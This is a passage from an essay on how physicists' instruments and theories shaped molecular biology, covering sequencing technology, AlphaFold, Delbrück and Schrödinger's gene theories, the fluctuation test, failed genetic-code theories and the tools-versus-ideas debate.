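The Human Genome Project's own sequence does not belong in the table, because its cost included mapping and a much more careful finish. NHGRI puts that cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Customers now also pay more than the figure in the last row. UMGC charges outside researchers at least $3,688 for 10 to 12 billion reads, or roughly $90 to $110 per genome before sample preparation. Cheaper genomes may also be less accurate and less complete. Illumina, which competes with Ultima and so has an interest in the result, reported that its own machines identified genetic variants more accurately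 and covered more of the genome than Ultima's previous model did.

These prices are for 30-fold coverage, which means each base is read 30 times on average. A single reading of each base isn't enough, because short reads contain errors and a person has two versions of nearly every chromosome. At 30-fold coverage, chance alone would leave a fraction e⁻³⁰ of the 3 billion bases unread, which is far less than one base, but about 21,000 bases would still have fewer than ten readings.

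### Reading single molecules

The machines that helped complete the genome in 2022 read individual molecules, and some rely on subtler physics than a camera and a laser. Pacific Biosciences fixes one polymerase at the bottom of a hole in a metal film. The hole is narrower than the light's wavelength, so the light fades exponentially inside it and illuminates only the bottom. The detector can therefore distinguish the dye on the nucleotide the polymerase is adding from the dyes on nucleotides floating above.

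Nanopore sequencing reads DNA from changes in an electric current rather than from light. A protein with a hole through it sits in a membrane between two salt solutions, and a voltage drives a current of ions through the hole. When a strand of DNA passes through, it partly blocks the current by an amount that depends on the bases in the hole. An enzyme feeds the strand through slowly enough for the changes in current to be measured. If five bases affect the current at once, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations to distinguish, and many give similar currents. A neural network trained on signals from DNA of known sequence turns the signal into bases. The protein and the enzyme come from biology, and the electronics must measure currents of a few trillionths of an ampere.

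Reads can be longer than 100,000 bases, enough to span many repeats. They cost more than short reads, and Oxford Nanopore is aiming for about $345 per genome, according to Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update*. The same article describes a newer method from Roche, which first converts DNA into a much larger synthetic molecule that is easier to read in the pore.

### AlphaFold and the two archives

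Cheap sequencing filled public databases with the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, nearly all translated from DNA. Crystallographers and electron microscopists had measured the shapes of far fewer. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, trained AlphaFold on both collections to predict a protein's shape from its sequence.

Biochemists had known since about 1960 that some proteins fold correctly by themselves in a test tube, so the sequence must largely determine the shape. In principle, a physicist could calculate the forces between all the atoms and find the most stable arrangement. But the number of possible arrangements is enormous, and a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, so small errors in the calculated forces can give the wrong shape. Researchers have simulated the folding of some small, fast-folding proteins this way, but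 that work did not lead to a reliable general method.

AlphaFold 2, which appeared in 2020, predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. Its developers trained a neural network on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. Given a new sequence, the program first finds related proteins from other species. If position 12 usually has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, but both charges are reversed in some species, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one would have spoiled the fit. The network combines many such clues with regularities in the known structures, then predicts the position of every atom and estimates its own error.

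AlphaFold's main test was a blind contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet released. In 2020 its typical error along the protein chain was about 1 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entry. Its designers used knowledge of chemistry and evolution, but nobody had to solve the physics of folding first. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that the network had learned an approximate version of that physics, because it could often distinguish good structures from bad ones without any related sequences.

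As of 2026, AlphaFold is most reliable for compact proteins with many known relatives. It also predicts how many proteins fit together, and AlphaFold 3, from 2024, extends this to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, with less consistent accuracy. AlphaFold is much weaker on proteins that change shape, because it tends to predict only one shape, and it does not show how a protein folds. Many stretches of human proteins have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually marks these as uncertain, while AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a false structure for them. Neither version reliably predicts the effect of a single harmful mutation.

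In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether AlphaFold 3 and similar programs had learned the physics of binding. They took a protein that binds the small molecule ATP and replaced the amino acids that bind it with ones that could not bind it. The programs still tended to put the ATP in its usual place.

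## What physicists' theories of the gene and the genetic code achieved

Some physicists who took up biology between the 1930s and the 1950s brought theories as well as instruments. They estimated the size of a gene, used quantum mechanics to explain why it is stable, and tried to work out the genetic code on paper. Some of the theoretical work succeeded. In 1943 Max Delbrück's mathematics helped to show that bacteria become resistant to viruses by random mutation, and in 1955 Francis Crick predicted a class of molecules that nobody had yet identified. But the theoretical codes were wrong, and in 1961 two biochemists refuted the most elegant of them using radioactive amino acids, a centrifuge and an extract of ground-up bacteria.

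### Bohr's lecture and the size of a gene

Niels Bohr gave his lecture "Light and Life" in Copenhagen in August 1932. In quantum physics, an experiment that fixes a particle's position makes its momentum uncertain, so no experiment can supply both. Bohr suggested that biologists might meet a similar limit, because finding out what every atom in an animal was doing would disturb the animal enough to kill it. They might therefore have to accept life as a basic fact, as physicists accept Planck's constant, which older physics could not explain. Bohr was not proposing a vital force, and historians still discuss how much he was proposing. *Genesis of What Is Life?*, a review of a collection of essays on the period, mentions the question of whether he expected biology to have fundamental new laws.

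Delbrück, a young quantum physicist in the audience, took the idea more literally. He moved to Berlin, where he worked for the physicist Lise Meitner and ran a private discussion group with biologists. He hoped that studying a simple enough form of life closely enough would reveal a paradox that ordinary physics could not resolve, but he never found one. Bohr's limit was also less strict than it sounded, because biochemists learned to keep many of a cell's processes going after destroying the cell.

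The discussion group produced a paper, which Delbrück wrote in 1935 with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer. Hermann Muller had shown in the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. Timoféeff-Ressovsky and Zimmer found that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose and did not depend on how quickly the flies received it. This suggested that a single hit, such as one that knocks an electron out of an atom, was enough to cause a mutation. If a mutation had required two hits, doubling the dose would have roughly quadrupled the number of mutations.

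The size of the target follows from the theory of random hits. If a dose produces D hits in each cubic centimetre, and a gene mutates whenever a hit lands inside a volume v, then

chance of mutation = 1 − e⁻ᵛᴰ ≈ vD for small doses

Suppose a dose produces 10¹⁶ hits per cubic centimetre and mutates a particular gene in one sperm cell in 10,000. Then v is 10⁻⁴ / 10¹⁶, or 10⁻²⁰ cubic centimetres, the volume of a cube about 22 Å on a side, with room for roughly a thousand atoms. Delbrück's estimate was of this order.

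He also offered an explanation of why genes are so stable and yet sometimes change. In his model, the gene is a molecule whose atoms can settle into more than one arrangement, with an energy barrier E between them. Random heat motion occasionally pushes the molecule over the barrier. The average wait is

t = τ · e^(E/kT)

where τ is about the time of one atomic vibration, say 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and kT is the typical energy of heat motion. If E is 30 times kT, the molecule changes after about a tenth of a second. At 50 times kT it lasts about 20 months, and at 60 times kT about 36,000 years. So ordinary chemical bonds could keep a gene unchanged for thousands of generations, and X-rays, which deliver far more energy in one place than the barrier requires, could still change it.

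The argument supported a correct conclusion, that a gene is a molecule or part of one. The number was much less reliable. A fairly short gene, with a thousand base pairs of DNA, contains more than 60,000 atoms. The calculation measures the region in which a hit causes one particular visible change, and it leaves out hits that cause damage indirectly, by breaking up nearby water. It also assumes that damage is permanent, but cells repair most of it. Nobody in 1935 knew about the repair enzymes, and quantum mechanics could not have revealed them.

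### Schrödinger's aperiodic crystal

Few people read the 1935 paper, which appeared in the proceedings of a learned society in Göttingen. Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, made its argument famous. He had settled in Dublin after leaving Austria, and he lectured there in February 1943 on how physics and chemistry could account for events inside a living organism. According to the Nobel Prize's *Perspectives*, he meant the lectures as "one small comment on a large and important question". They became the book *What Is Life?* the next year.

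Schrödinger began by asking how anything as small as a gene could be reliable. The laws that physicists use for gases and liquids are averages over many molecules. If a law predicts that n molecules will be in some region, the actual number will typically differ by about √n, so the relative error is about 1/√n. That is 0.1 per cent for a million molecules, but about 3 per cent for a thousand. A gene of a thousand atoms should therefore behave erratically, yet families pass on some features unchanged for centuries. Schrödinger adopted Delbrück's explanation that chemical bonds hold a gene's atoms in place, as they do in a solid.

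But an ordinary crystal repeats the same small group of atoms, so it can hold very little information. Schrödinger therefore argued that the gene had to be an "aperiodic crystal", a solid in which the atoms have fixed places but the pattern does not repeat. He suggested that the arrangement of the atoms was a "code-script" for the development of the whole organism. He used Morse code to show that a few kinds of sign are enough, since dots and dashes in groups of up to four give 30 different letters (2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

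DNA fits Schrödinger's description, but so does a protein, which he, like most geneticists then, supposed the gene to be. Anyone who accepted both his argument and the tetranucleotide hypothesis would have ruled DNA out, because a molecule that repeats the same four bases in the same order is periodic. His theory specified the kind of molecule to look for, but experimenters had to identify it.

In *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger also thought that living matter probably obeyed a "new type of physical law", but biologists have not needed one. The historian Daniel Kevles explains that this law was to be genuinely physical and consistent with the known laws. *What Is Life? Revisited* (2025) suggests that Schrödinger's biological proposals make most sense as part of his long dispute with other physicists over how to interpret and extend quantum mechanics. It also argues that his emphasis on a rigid,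 highly specific gene encouraged molecular biologists to think of the cell as a piece of engineering, a view that fits recent experiments less and less well.

Perutz reread Schrödinger's book in 1987 and was disappointed. He wrote that "what was true in his book was not original", and that people already knew in 1944 that most of the original part was false. He thought the book's main merit was to rescue the 1935 paper from obscurity, and he criticized it most for ignoring chemistry. Enzymes, which Schrödinger hardly discussed, explain much of the order that he found puzzling. Perutz's verdict seems a little harsh, since the comparison with a written code did not come from the 1935 paper and later proved apt.

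There is better evidence that Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* drew people into molecular biology. James Watson wrote that on reading it he "became polarized towards finding the secret of the gene" (quoted by William Kingston). In August 1953 Francis Crick sent Schrödinger the double helix papers, with a letter saying that the book had influenced both him and Watson and that "aperiodic crystal" seemed likely to prove a very apt term (discussed in Cobb 2015). Schrödinger's biographer believed that without the book molecular biology would have developed more slowly and lost some of its best people.

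The historian Edward Yoxen was more doubtful. Olby reports Yoxen's finding that readers in the 1940s thought the book was mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder tends to increase. The passage on the code-script is short, and it looks central now because we know how important the genetic code became. Physicists also had other reasons to leave their subject. François Jacob recalled that after the war many young physicists were disgusted by the military use of atomic energy. Crick's letter is some evidence against Yoxen's view, since Crick wrote it years before anybody had deciphered any of the code. But it is evidence only about why two men chose a problem.

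Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who turned to biology after the war, thought physicists brought "an attitude" to the field rather than skills. He said they were convinced that its mysteries could be solved, when few biologists were. Harold Varmus, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, quoted this in a 1999 lecture and added that the physicists who helped found molecular genetics were not really doing physics.

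### The fluctuation test

Delbrück's best theoretical result in biology came from a question about bacteria. If a biologist adds phage to a cloudy bacterial culture, the liquid clears as the bacteria burst. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again with bacteria that the phage cannot infect, and their descendants are resistant too. Biologists did not know whether contact with the phage made a few bacteria resistant, or whether a few had mutated beforehand and the phage killed all the others. They could not check directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to expose it to phage.

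Many biologists doubted that bacteria had genes, and the physical sciences supplied theories to both sides of the dispute. Cyril Hinshelwood, an influential physical chemist, had produced mathematical models that he claimed proved that all inherited changes in bacteria came from shifts in their chemical equilibria rather than from mutations.

Salvador Luria read the 1935 paper in Rome while training in radiology, according to Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck Jackpots and Epiphanies*, and later worked with Delbrück in the United States. He tried to measure how the proportion of resistant bacteria changed as a culture grew, but his counts varied wildly between cultures. In February 1943, at a faculty dance at Indiana University, he was teasing a colleague who kept losing dimes in a slot machine when the man hit the jackpot. Luria then thought that the variation might be the answer to his question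 rather than an experimental nuisance. He wrote to Delbrück, who replied on a postcard that he was working out the mathematical theory.

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, first worked out what each explanation predicts for a set of similar cultures. If the phage causes the resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the survivors are a random sample. The number of survivors per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean.

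If resistance comes from earlier mutations, each mutant passes it on to all its descendants. Take a culture that has grown to N bacteria, each with a chance a of mutating in any generation. Counting back k generations, the culture had N/2ᵏ bacteria, so the expected number of mutations is aN/2ᵏ. Each of those mutants has 2ᵏ descendants by the time of the test. When aN is 1, the contributions are:

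| Generations before the test | Expected mutations | Descendants of each mutant | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

Every generation adds the same amount to the mean number of resistant bacteria. But early mutations are rare and leave a huge number of descendants, so most cultures should have few resistant bacteria and an occasional culture should have a great many. The variance should therefore be far above the mean.

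Luria first checked that his counting method did not cause the variation. Ten samples from a single culture averaged 16.7 resistant colonies with a variance of 15, as expected from random sampling. Counts from separate cultures varied far more. In one series of nine cultures, the average was 26.8 and the variance 1,217. In another series, of twenty small cultures, the average was 11.35 and the variance 694. The samples from eleven of these twenty contained no resistant bacteria, six contained between one and six each, and the remaining three contained 35, 64 and 107.

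The cultures without resistant bacteria also give an estimate of the mutation rate. The number of mutations in a culture, as opposed to the number of mutants, does follow a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the fraction of cultures with no mutation at all is

p₀ = e⁻ᵐ, so m = −ln p₀

In the series of twenty, p₀ is 11/20, or 0.55, and −ln(0.55) is about 0.6 mutations per culture. This is too low, because Luria plated only 40 per cent of each culture and could have missed small families of mutants in the rest. Statisticians later found a way to allow for the unplated part, which raises the figure to about 1.0. Luria and Delbrück based their own calculation on a larger series in which they plated all of each culture. In that series, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, which gives m = 1.10. Each culture contained 240 million bacteria, so the rate was about three mutations in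 every billion divisions.

Luria and Delbrück's theory fit the data well but not perfectly. When they estimated the mutation rate from the average number of mutants instead, it came out about five times higher. The counts also varied more than the theory predicted in nearly every experiment. They attributed both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations, and suggested that the mutation rate might be higher while the bacteria were growing fast. These discrepancies did not support the rival explanation, which predicted a variance tens or hundreds of times too small.

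The experiment used Petri dishes and phage, and required no new instrument from physics. A footnote in the paper divides the credit as "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L.", which is evidence that physicists contributed more than equipment. But the idea that the resistant bacteria were mutants came from bacteriologists, including Macfarlane Burnet, who had published evidence for it in 1929. Delbrück supplied the statistics that turned their idea into a precise prediction. The theory did not explain what a gene consists of, and Luria and Delbrück warned that the likeness between these bacterial changes and mutations in higher organisms might be "merely a formal one".

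The mathematics soon became a method for measuring mutation rates, and geneticists still use it in fluctuation tests. The theory of random mutation turns the raw counts into a rate, much as the sedimentation equation turns measurements from the ultracentrifuge into a result.

### Gamow's diamonds

In 1953 Watson and Crick wrote that the order of the bases in DNA probably carries the genetic information. George Gamow, a theoretical physicist who had helped develop the Big Bang theory, read this and tried to work out how four bases could specify the amino acids in a protein. He had no experience in biology. By October he had a scheme, which he sent to Linus Pauling.

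Gamow noticed that neighbouring bases in DNA are 3.4 Å apart and neighbouring amino acids in a stretched protein chain about 3.7 Å. He proposed that proteins form directly on the double helix, with each amino acid fitting into a diamond-shaped hollow between four bases. The bases at the left and right corners belong to one pair, and those at the top and bottom come from the pairs above and below. There are 64 possible diamonds. Gamow assumed that an amino acid would fit equally well if the left and right bases, or the top and bottom ones, swapped places. That leaves two kinds of pair for the sides and ten combinations for the top and bottom, which makes 20 kinds of diamond.

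Nearly all proteins are made from the same set of 20 amino acids, but nobody had established this in 1953. According to Roth's *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Gamow had a list of 25 and took the first 20 because his code had room for no more. Watson and Crick thought his list was full of mistakes and wrote their own, working from sources that the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* describes as dispersed and confused. Their list also had 20 entries and is still the standard one.

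The diamond code made definite predictions, so it was easy to test. Each base belonged to more than one diamond, which restricted the amino acids that could be neighbours. Only one amino acid could appear on both sides of an amino acid such as tyrosine, but chemists had already found both serine-tyrosine-serine and leucine-tyrosine-leucine in proteins. In an overlapping code, changing one base should also usually change two or three amino acids in a row, but sheep insulin differs from rat insulin in only one.

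The biologist Sydney Brenner ruled out all codes in which successive triplets share two bases. In such a code, only four triplets can follow any given triplet, so an amino acid with 17 different neighbours on one side would need at least five triplets of its own. Brenner went through the known protein sequences by hand and found that an overlapping code would need at least 70 triplets, but four bases make only 64.

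Protein sequences that Frederick Sanger and other chemists had obtained for other purposes were enough to refute Gamow without further experiment. But his failure was useful. He founded the RNA Tie Club, an informal network with one member for each amino acid. Its members, who included the physicists Edward Teller and Richard Feynman, circulated speculative notes on the code, and each received a tie with a picture of a nucleic acid on it. Crick wrote that without Gamow the whole problem would have been neglected.

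### A code without commas

Crick proposed the next scheme with the theoretical chemists John Griffith and Leslie Orgel. They assumed that the code does not overlap and that three bases specify each amino acid, since two would give only 16 combinations. But nothing in the chain seemed to mark where one triplet ends and the next begins. A cell reading GACCUGCUA could divide it into GAC, CUG and CUA, or start one base later and get ACC, UGC and so on.

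In *Comma-less Codes*, a note for the RNA Tie Club, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) supposed that only some triplets stand for an amino acid and the others are nonsense. If evolution had chosen the meaningful triplets well, every reading that started in the wrong place would produce nonsense, so the cell could not misread the sequence. They then asked how many triplets could be meaningful.

A triplet of three identical bases cannot be. If AAA stood for an amino acid, two of those amino acids in a row would need AAAAAA, and the cell could read AAA starting at the second or third base. That rules out four of the 64 triplets. The other 60 fall into groups of three that differ only in where the cycle starts, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. If AGU has a meaning, AGUAGU must be possible, and it contains both GUA and UAG out of step. So at most one triplet in each group can have a meaning:

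(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

This is only an upper limit, so they also had to show that a code could reach it. If the bases are numbered from 1 to 4, one such code consists of every triplet whose middle number is greater than the first and at least as great as the last. There are 20 of these: 2 with a 2 in the middle, 6 with a 3 and 12 with a 4. The numbers in each triplet rise from the first place to the second and never rise from the second to the third. If reading starts one or two bases late, every triplet read breaks this rule.

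Twenty was the right answer, and many people found it hard to believe that this was an accident. Brenner called it "a very brilliant theory" in an interview for Web of Stories, and he and others began to ask how often nonsense triplets occur. According to Roth, the comma-free code dominated thinking about the genetic code for years. Its inventors were more careful, and ended their note by remarking that the result might have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem". When they published it in 1957, they wrote that their assumptions were too precarious for much confidence without experimental support.

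They were right to worry, because Gamow's diamonds had also given exactly 20, from assumptions about cavities in DNA unrelated to commas. When two incompatible theories both produce the right number, the number cannot be strong evidence for either. Svedberg's law of protein subunits had similarly agreed with many weights partly because agreement was easy. The comma-free code made other predictions, including that a chain of identical bases would specify nothing, but no one could test that until biochemists could make such a chain and get a cell's machinery to read it.

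### What Nirenberg and Matthaei found

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei worked at the National Institutes of Health near Washington, and neither belonged to the RNA Tie Club. They wanted to find out whether RNA directs protein synthesis in a test tube, and described their results in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli upon Naturally Occurring or Synthetic Polyribonucleotides* (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961).

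They broke open *E. coli* by grinding it with powdered alumina, removed the debris in a centrifuge, and destroyed the bacterial DNA with an enzyme. They then spun the extract faster, at 105,000 times gravity, to separate the ribosomes, the particles on which cells build proteins, from the rest of the liquid. After recombining the two, they added an energy source, amino acids labelled with carbon-14, and the RNA they wanted to test. They let the mixture react for up to an hour, then precipitated the protein and measured its radioactivity.

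Natural RNA raised the count several-fold. The experimenters then tried artificial RNA with only one kind of base, or a random mixture of two, and looked for protein containing labelled phenylalanine.

| RNA added | Counts per minute per milligram of protein |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Uracil only (U) | 39,800 |
| Adenine only (A) | 50 |
| Cytosine only (C) | 38 |
| Adenine and uracil, two to one | 53 |

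The chain of U's raised the count for phenylalanine 900-fold but had little effect on 17 other amino acids, so the extract was apparently making a chain of phenylalanine and almost nothing else. Nirenberg and Matthaei checked this by comparing the product with a chemist's sample of pure phenylalanine chains. Both resisted the same acid treatment and dissolved in one unusual solvent but in none of about fifteen others. The reaction also stopped when they left out the ribosomes or the energy supply, as ordinary protein synthesis would.

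Under the comma-free code, UUU could not specify anything, so the experiment contradicted the code. In a note added in proof, Nirenberg and Matthaei reported that a chain of C's specifies proline, which also contradicted it. They did not mention the comma-free code, and they said they had not yet shown how many U's it takes to specify one phenylalanine.

Crick, Brenner and two colleagues answered that question a few months later with a purely genetic experiment. Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?* presents their argument. They used phage mutants that had apparently gained or lost a single base, which almost always destroyed the gene's function completely. Combining a gain with a nearby loss often restored it, and so did combining three gains. The simplest explanation is that the cell reads three bases at a time from a fixed starting point. One extra base changes how all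 the bases after it are grouped, and three extra bases restore the original grouping beyond them. This was also evidence against the comma-free code, in which the cell would have returned to the correct reading soon after the extra base.

Over the next few years biochemists used artificial RNA to work out what the other triplets mean. Of the 64 triplets, 61 specify amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Some amino acids have six triplets and others only one. Nobody had deduced this pattern, and no simple calculation explains why there are 20 amino acids.

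Work on the genetic code was the closest this history comes to a direct contest between theory and tools. Some of the cleverest theorists of the time had worked on the code for eight years when biochemists settled the meaning of the first triplet, using carbon-14, ultracentrifuges, artificial RNA and a cell-free extract. Only part of that equipment came from physics. The artificial RNA depended on an enzyme that biochemists had discovered in the 1950s, and the extract grew out of work on rat liver at Harvard.

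### Crick's adaptors

Crick had made a much better prediction before the comma-free code. *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis* (Crick, 1955), another note for the RNA Tie Club, started from Crick's objections to Gamow. Amino acids such as valine and leucine differ mainly in the shape of a greasy side group. Crick could not see how DNA or RNA could distinguish them, because neither has hollows of the right shape. A nucleic acid does, however, have a pattern of places where hydrogen bonds can form.

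Crick therefore proposed that an enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which forms hydrogen bonds with the right place on the template, so the amino acid itself never touches the template. In the simplest version there would be 20 kinds of adaptor and 20 enzymes to load them. He thought the adaptors might be short pieces of nucleic acid, and he allowed for more than one adaptor per amino acid, in which case several combinations of bases could specify the same amino acid. The proposal was essentially right, and biologists call the adaptors transfer RNA.

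Crick's adaptor hypothesis had very little effect, however. According to *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022), Watson told Crick that he disliked adaptors, and Brenner later recalled that biochemists in London called the idea ridiculous when Crick presented it to them in 1956. They argued that if the 20 enzymes it required existed, they would already have found them.

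Biochemists were finding the molecules Crick had proposed. At Harvard, Paul Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland had been following amino acids labelled with carbon-14 through extracts of rat liver, which they separated into fractions with a centrifuge. They discovered enzymes that prepare amino acids for use, and then a small RNA to which the amino acids become attached on the way into a protein. They had not heard of Crick's note. Crick and Zamecnik attended the same conference in New Hampshire in June 1956, but Zamecnik left before Crick's talk, and Crick learned of the discovery only in January 1957. He was slow to accept that this RNA was his adaptor, because it was much larger than he had expected.

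Fry concludes that theories have generally failed to predict how complicated molecular systems work, because a theorist cannot allow for parts that nobody has discovered. He treats the adaptor as a rare exception, but admits others, including Watson and Crick's account of how DNA copies itself and Jacob and Monod's theory of how bacteria switch genes on and off. He also describes the Harvard work as free of any guiding theory, although he notes that Zamecnik at first believed that digestive enzymes made proteins by running in reverse. That theory was wrong, but the extracts and labelled amino acids worked just as well.

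The adaptor hypothesis is the closest thing here to a counterexample to the claim that biology kept physicists' tools and not their theories. Crick, a physicist by training, gave a general account of how genes specify proteins. It predicted molecules that nobody had identified, and biologists have kept it. But his argument relied on chemistry, specifically the shapes of amino acids and the places where hydrogen bonds can form, and used none of Bohr's new principles or Schrödinger's new laws. Hoagland and Zamecnik were also already finding the molecules independently, so transfer RNA would probably have been discovered at about the same time without Crick's note.

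## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the five instruments, only X-ray crystallography came entirely from physicists. Svedberg and Hevesy were chemists, electrical engineers built the electron microscope, and the sequencing method that most laboratories adopted came from a biochemist.

| Instrument | Builders and training | Theory needed to read it | Question it settled | False conclusion | What corrected it |
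|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray crystallography | Max von Laue, Lawrence Bragg (physics) | how waves scatter from regularly spaced atoms | whether a protein has a definite structure | the keratin chain repeats every 5.1 Å | Pauling's α-helix, and the 1.5 Å spot that Perutz found |
| Ultracentrifuge | Theodor Svedberg (chemistry) | sedimentation and diffusion | whether all molecules of a protein weigh the same | every protein's weight is a multiple of 17,500 | more weights, then amino acid sequences |
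| Isotope labelling | George de Hevesy, Harold Urey (chemistry) | radioactive decay or mass, and what cells do with atoms | whether the body constantly replaces its proteins | living cells may hardly renew their proteins (suggested from work on bacteria) | the discovery of how cells break proteins down |
| Electron microscopy | Ernst Ruska, Max Knoll (electrical engineering) | electron optics, and what preparation does to a cell | what viruses look like | bacteria contain mesosomes | freezing cells without chemicals |
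| DNA sequencing | Frederick Sanger (biochemistry), Walter Gilbert (theoretical physics) | how an enzyme copies DNA, or how chemicals break it | the order of the bases in a gene | several bases look like one where bands pile up | reading the opposite strand |

Most of these false conclusions came from misinterpreting accurate measurements. Keratin does give a spot at 5.1 Å, growing bacteria do renew very little of their protein, and the fixed cells did contain bags of membrane. Sequencing gels are an exception, because the bands themselves were in the wrong places.

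Results from two instruments could also support the same false idea. Svedberg's standard units and Astbury's X-ray spacings both fitted the idea that proteins are built from repeating sequences of amino acids. Olby explains that a repeating sequence could make up a unit of standard size, and that if the rarest amino acid recurred at regular intervals, it would produce the long spacings on Astbury's films. The idea was reasonable because silk and collagen, two of the proteins chemists had studied most, do have repeating sequences, but most proteins don't. The agreement between centrifuge and X-rays was weak evidence because people had interpreted both sets of results with the same assumption in mind.

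The physics instruments usually took a long time to become useful in biology. Von Laue's colleagues saw X-ray diffraction in 1912, but nobody got sharp spots from a protein crystal until 1934. Hevesy published the idea of tracers in 1913, and in 1935 he found that bone exchanges its phosphorus. The electron microscope dates from 1931, the first pictures of viruses from 1939 and the first good pictures of cells from 1945. Svedberg and Sanger didn't have to wait. Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge to study colloids, and most people thought proteins were colloids. Sanger developed his method to read DNA.

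Much of the delay came from getting suitable specimens. Bernal got diffraction spots with ordinary X-ray apparatus by keeping the crystal wet. Perutz needed a mercury compound from a chemist, Franklin needed Signer's DNA, and microscopists needed a plastic they could slice. The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. Meselson and Stahl published their experiment more than thirty years after Svedberg's first run with haemoglobin, but only a year after the first paper on the density gradient.

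### The case for tools

The physicist Freeman Dyson made the general argument in *Imagined Worlds* (1997) that new tools drive more scientific revolutions than new concepts do. In 500 years he counted seven revolutions driven by concepts, from Copernicus to quantum mechanics, and about twenty driven by tools. He blamed Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for persuading people that concepts drive all revolutions, when Kuhn had generalised from the theoretical physics of the 1920s. Dyson preferred the work of the historian Peter Galison, who wrote about the machines of particle physics.

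Science writers have applied Dyson's idea of tool-driven revolutions to molecular biology. Jogalekar (2010), in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, calls the field unthinkable without X-ray diffraction. He adds that John Randall, who improved British radar during the war, brought Wilkins and Franklin to King's College. Dyson himself used the double helix as a main example. The example is awkward because Watson and Crick got the molecule's dimensions from X-rays but the base pairs from chemistry.

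Dyson's position was also milder than his count suggests. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, he held in a later essay that tools drive revolutions as much as ideas do, or even more. He wrote of Kuhn's and Galison's accounts that "both pictures are true and neither is complete", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *kuhn and galison* (2019).

In a much-quoted remark, Sydney Brenner said that science advances through "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". *Life sentences* (Brenner, 2002) describes his search for the source after an editor asked where he had said it and he couldn't remember. A dictionary of quotations cited *Nature* of 5 May 1980, but there was no issue on that date. Brenner later came across his handwritten notes for a talk in Basel on 20 March 1980, and then found a report of the meeting in *Nature* of 5 June.

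In the notes, unlike the famous version, Brenner spoke about "our subject", not science in general, and about the "interplay" of techniques, discoveries and ideas. The report in *Nature* left out "interplay". He ranked techniques first, but an interplay means that they also depend on discoveries and ideas. His task in Basel was to look back on biology in the 1970s, when many of the important new techniques, including sequencing, came from biochemistry.

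In the same talk, Brenner worried that young biologists had begun to feel that resources and logistics mattered more than ingenuity. Elsewhere, in a remark quoted on the blog *In the Words of Sydney Brenner* (2008), he complained that an "orgy of fact extraction" had left biology with a "debt of theory".

### Counting tools and discoveries

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has tried to settle the matter quantitatively. His book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that new methods and tools spark major breakthroughs. The historian Derek de Solla Price made a similar claim in 1963 (cited in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, 2026), but he had no list of discoveries to test it on.

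Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, assembled 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022 and 228 more from seven books about the greatest scientists and discoveries. He found that every Nobel discovery required a "sophisticated" method or instrument. But his definition is so wide that it is hard to imagine a discovery that would not qualify. It includes mathematics and statistics, so Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes counts as using such a method.

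A summary on the job site AcademicJobs of another of his papers shows the same difficulty. In 25 per cent of the Nobel discoveries the discoverers invented the tool they used, in 47 per cent they used somebody else's, and in 28 per cent the discovery was itself a tool. These figures add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no category for a discovery that did not depend on a tool.

In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) looks at ten methods that led to many later Nobel discoveries. He lists the inventor's field as physics for five, chemistry for four, and statistics and genetics for one. He concludes that such tools generally come from practical people who run into the limits of older tools, and not from abstract theorising. He credits one of the ten, X-ray diffraction, to von Laue alone, but von Laue's part was theoretical, and Friedrich and Knipping did the experiment. *Revolutions in Chemistry*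 makes the related point that inventors of later instruments often built them to solve a particular research problem.

Krauss counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recent and the discoverer was the first to apply it to that problem. This takes judgement in cases like Bernal's photograph of pepsin, which was the first of its kind but used X-ray diffraction, a technique already 22 years old. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) argues that lucky discoveries, about one in six of the total, mostly follow soon after a new tool, but Bernal's luck was in his crystals rather than in having a new tool.

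Any list of successes has a more basic problem. Suppose scientists carry out 10,000 projects, 9,000 with a new tool and 1,000 without. If 1 per cent of the projects in each group lead to a major discovery, there will be 90 discoveries with new tools and 10 without. Anyone who looked only at those 100 discoveries would think new tools were decisive, although in this example they made no difference. Measuring the effect of tools would also require data on the projects that failed.

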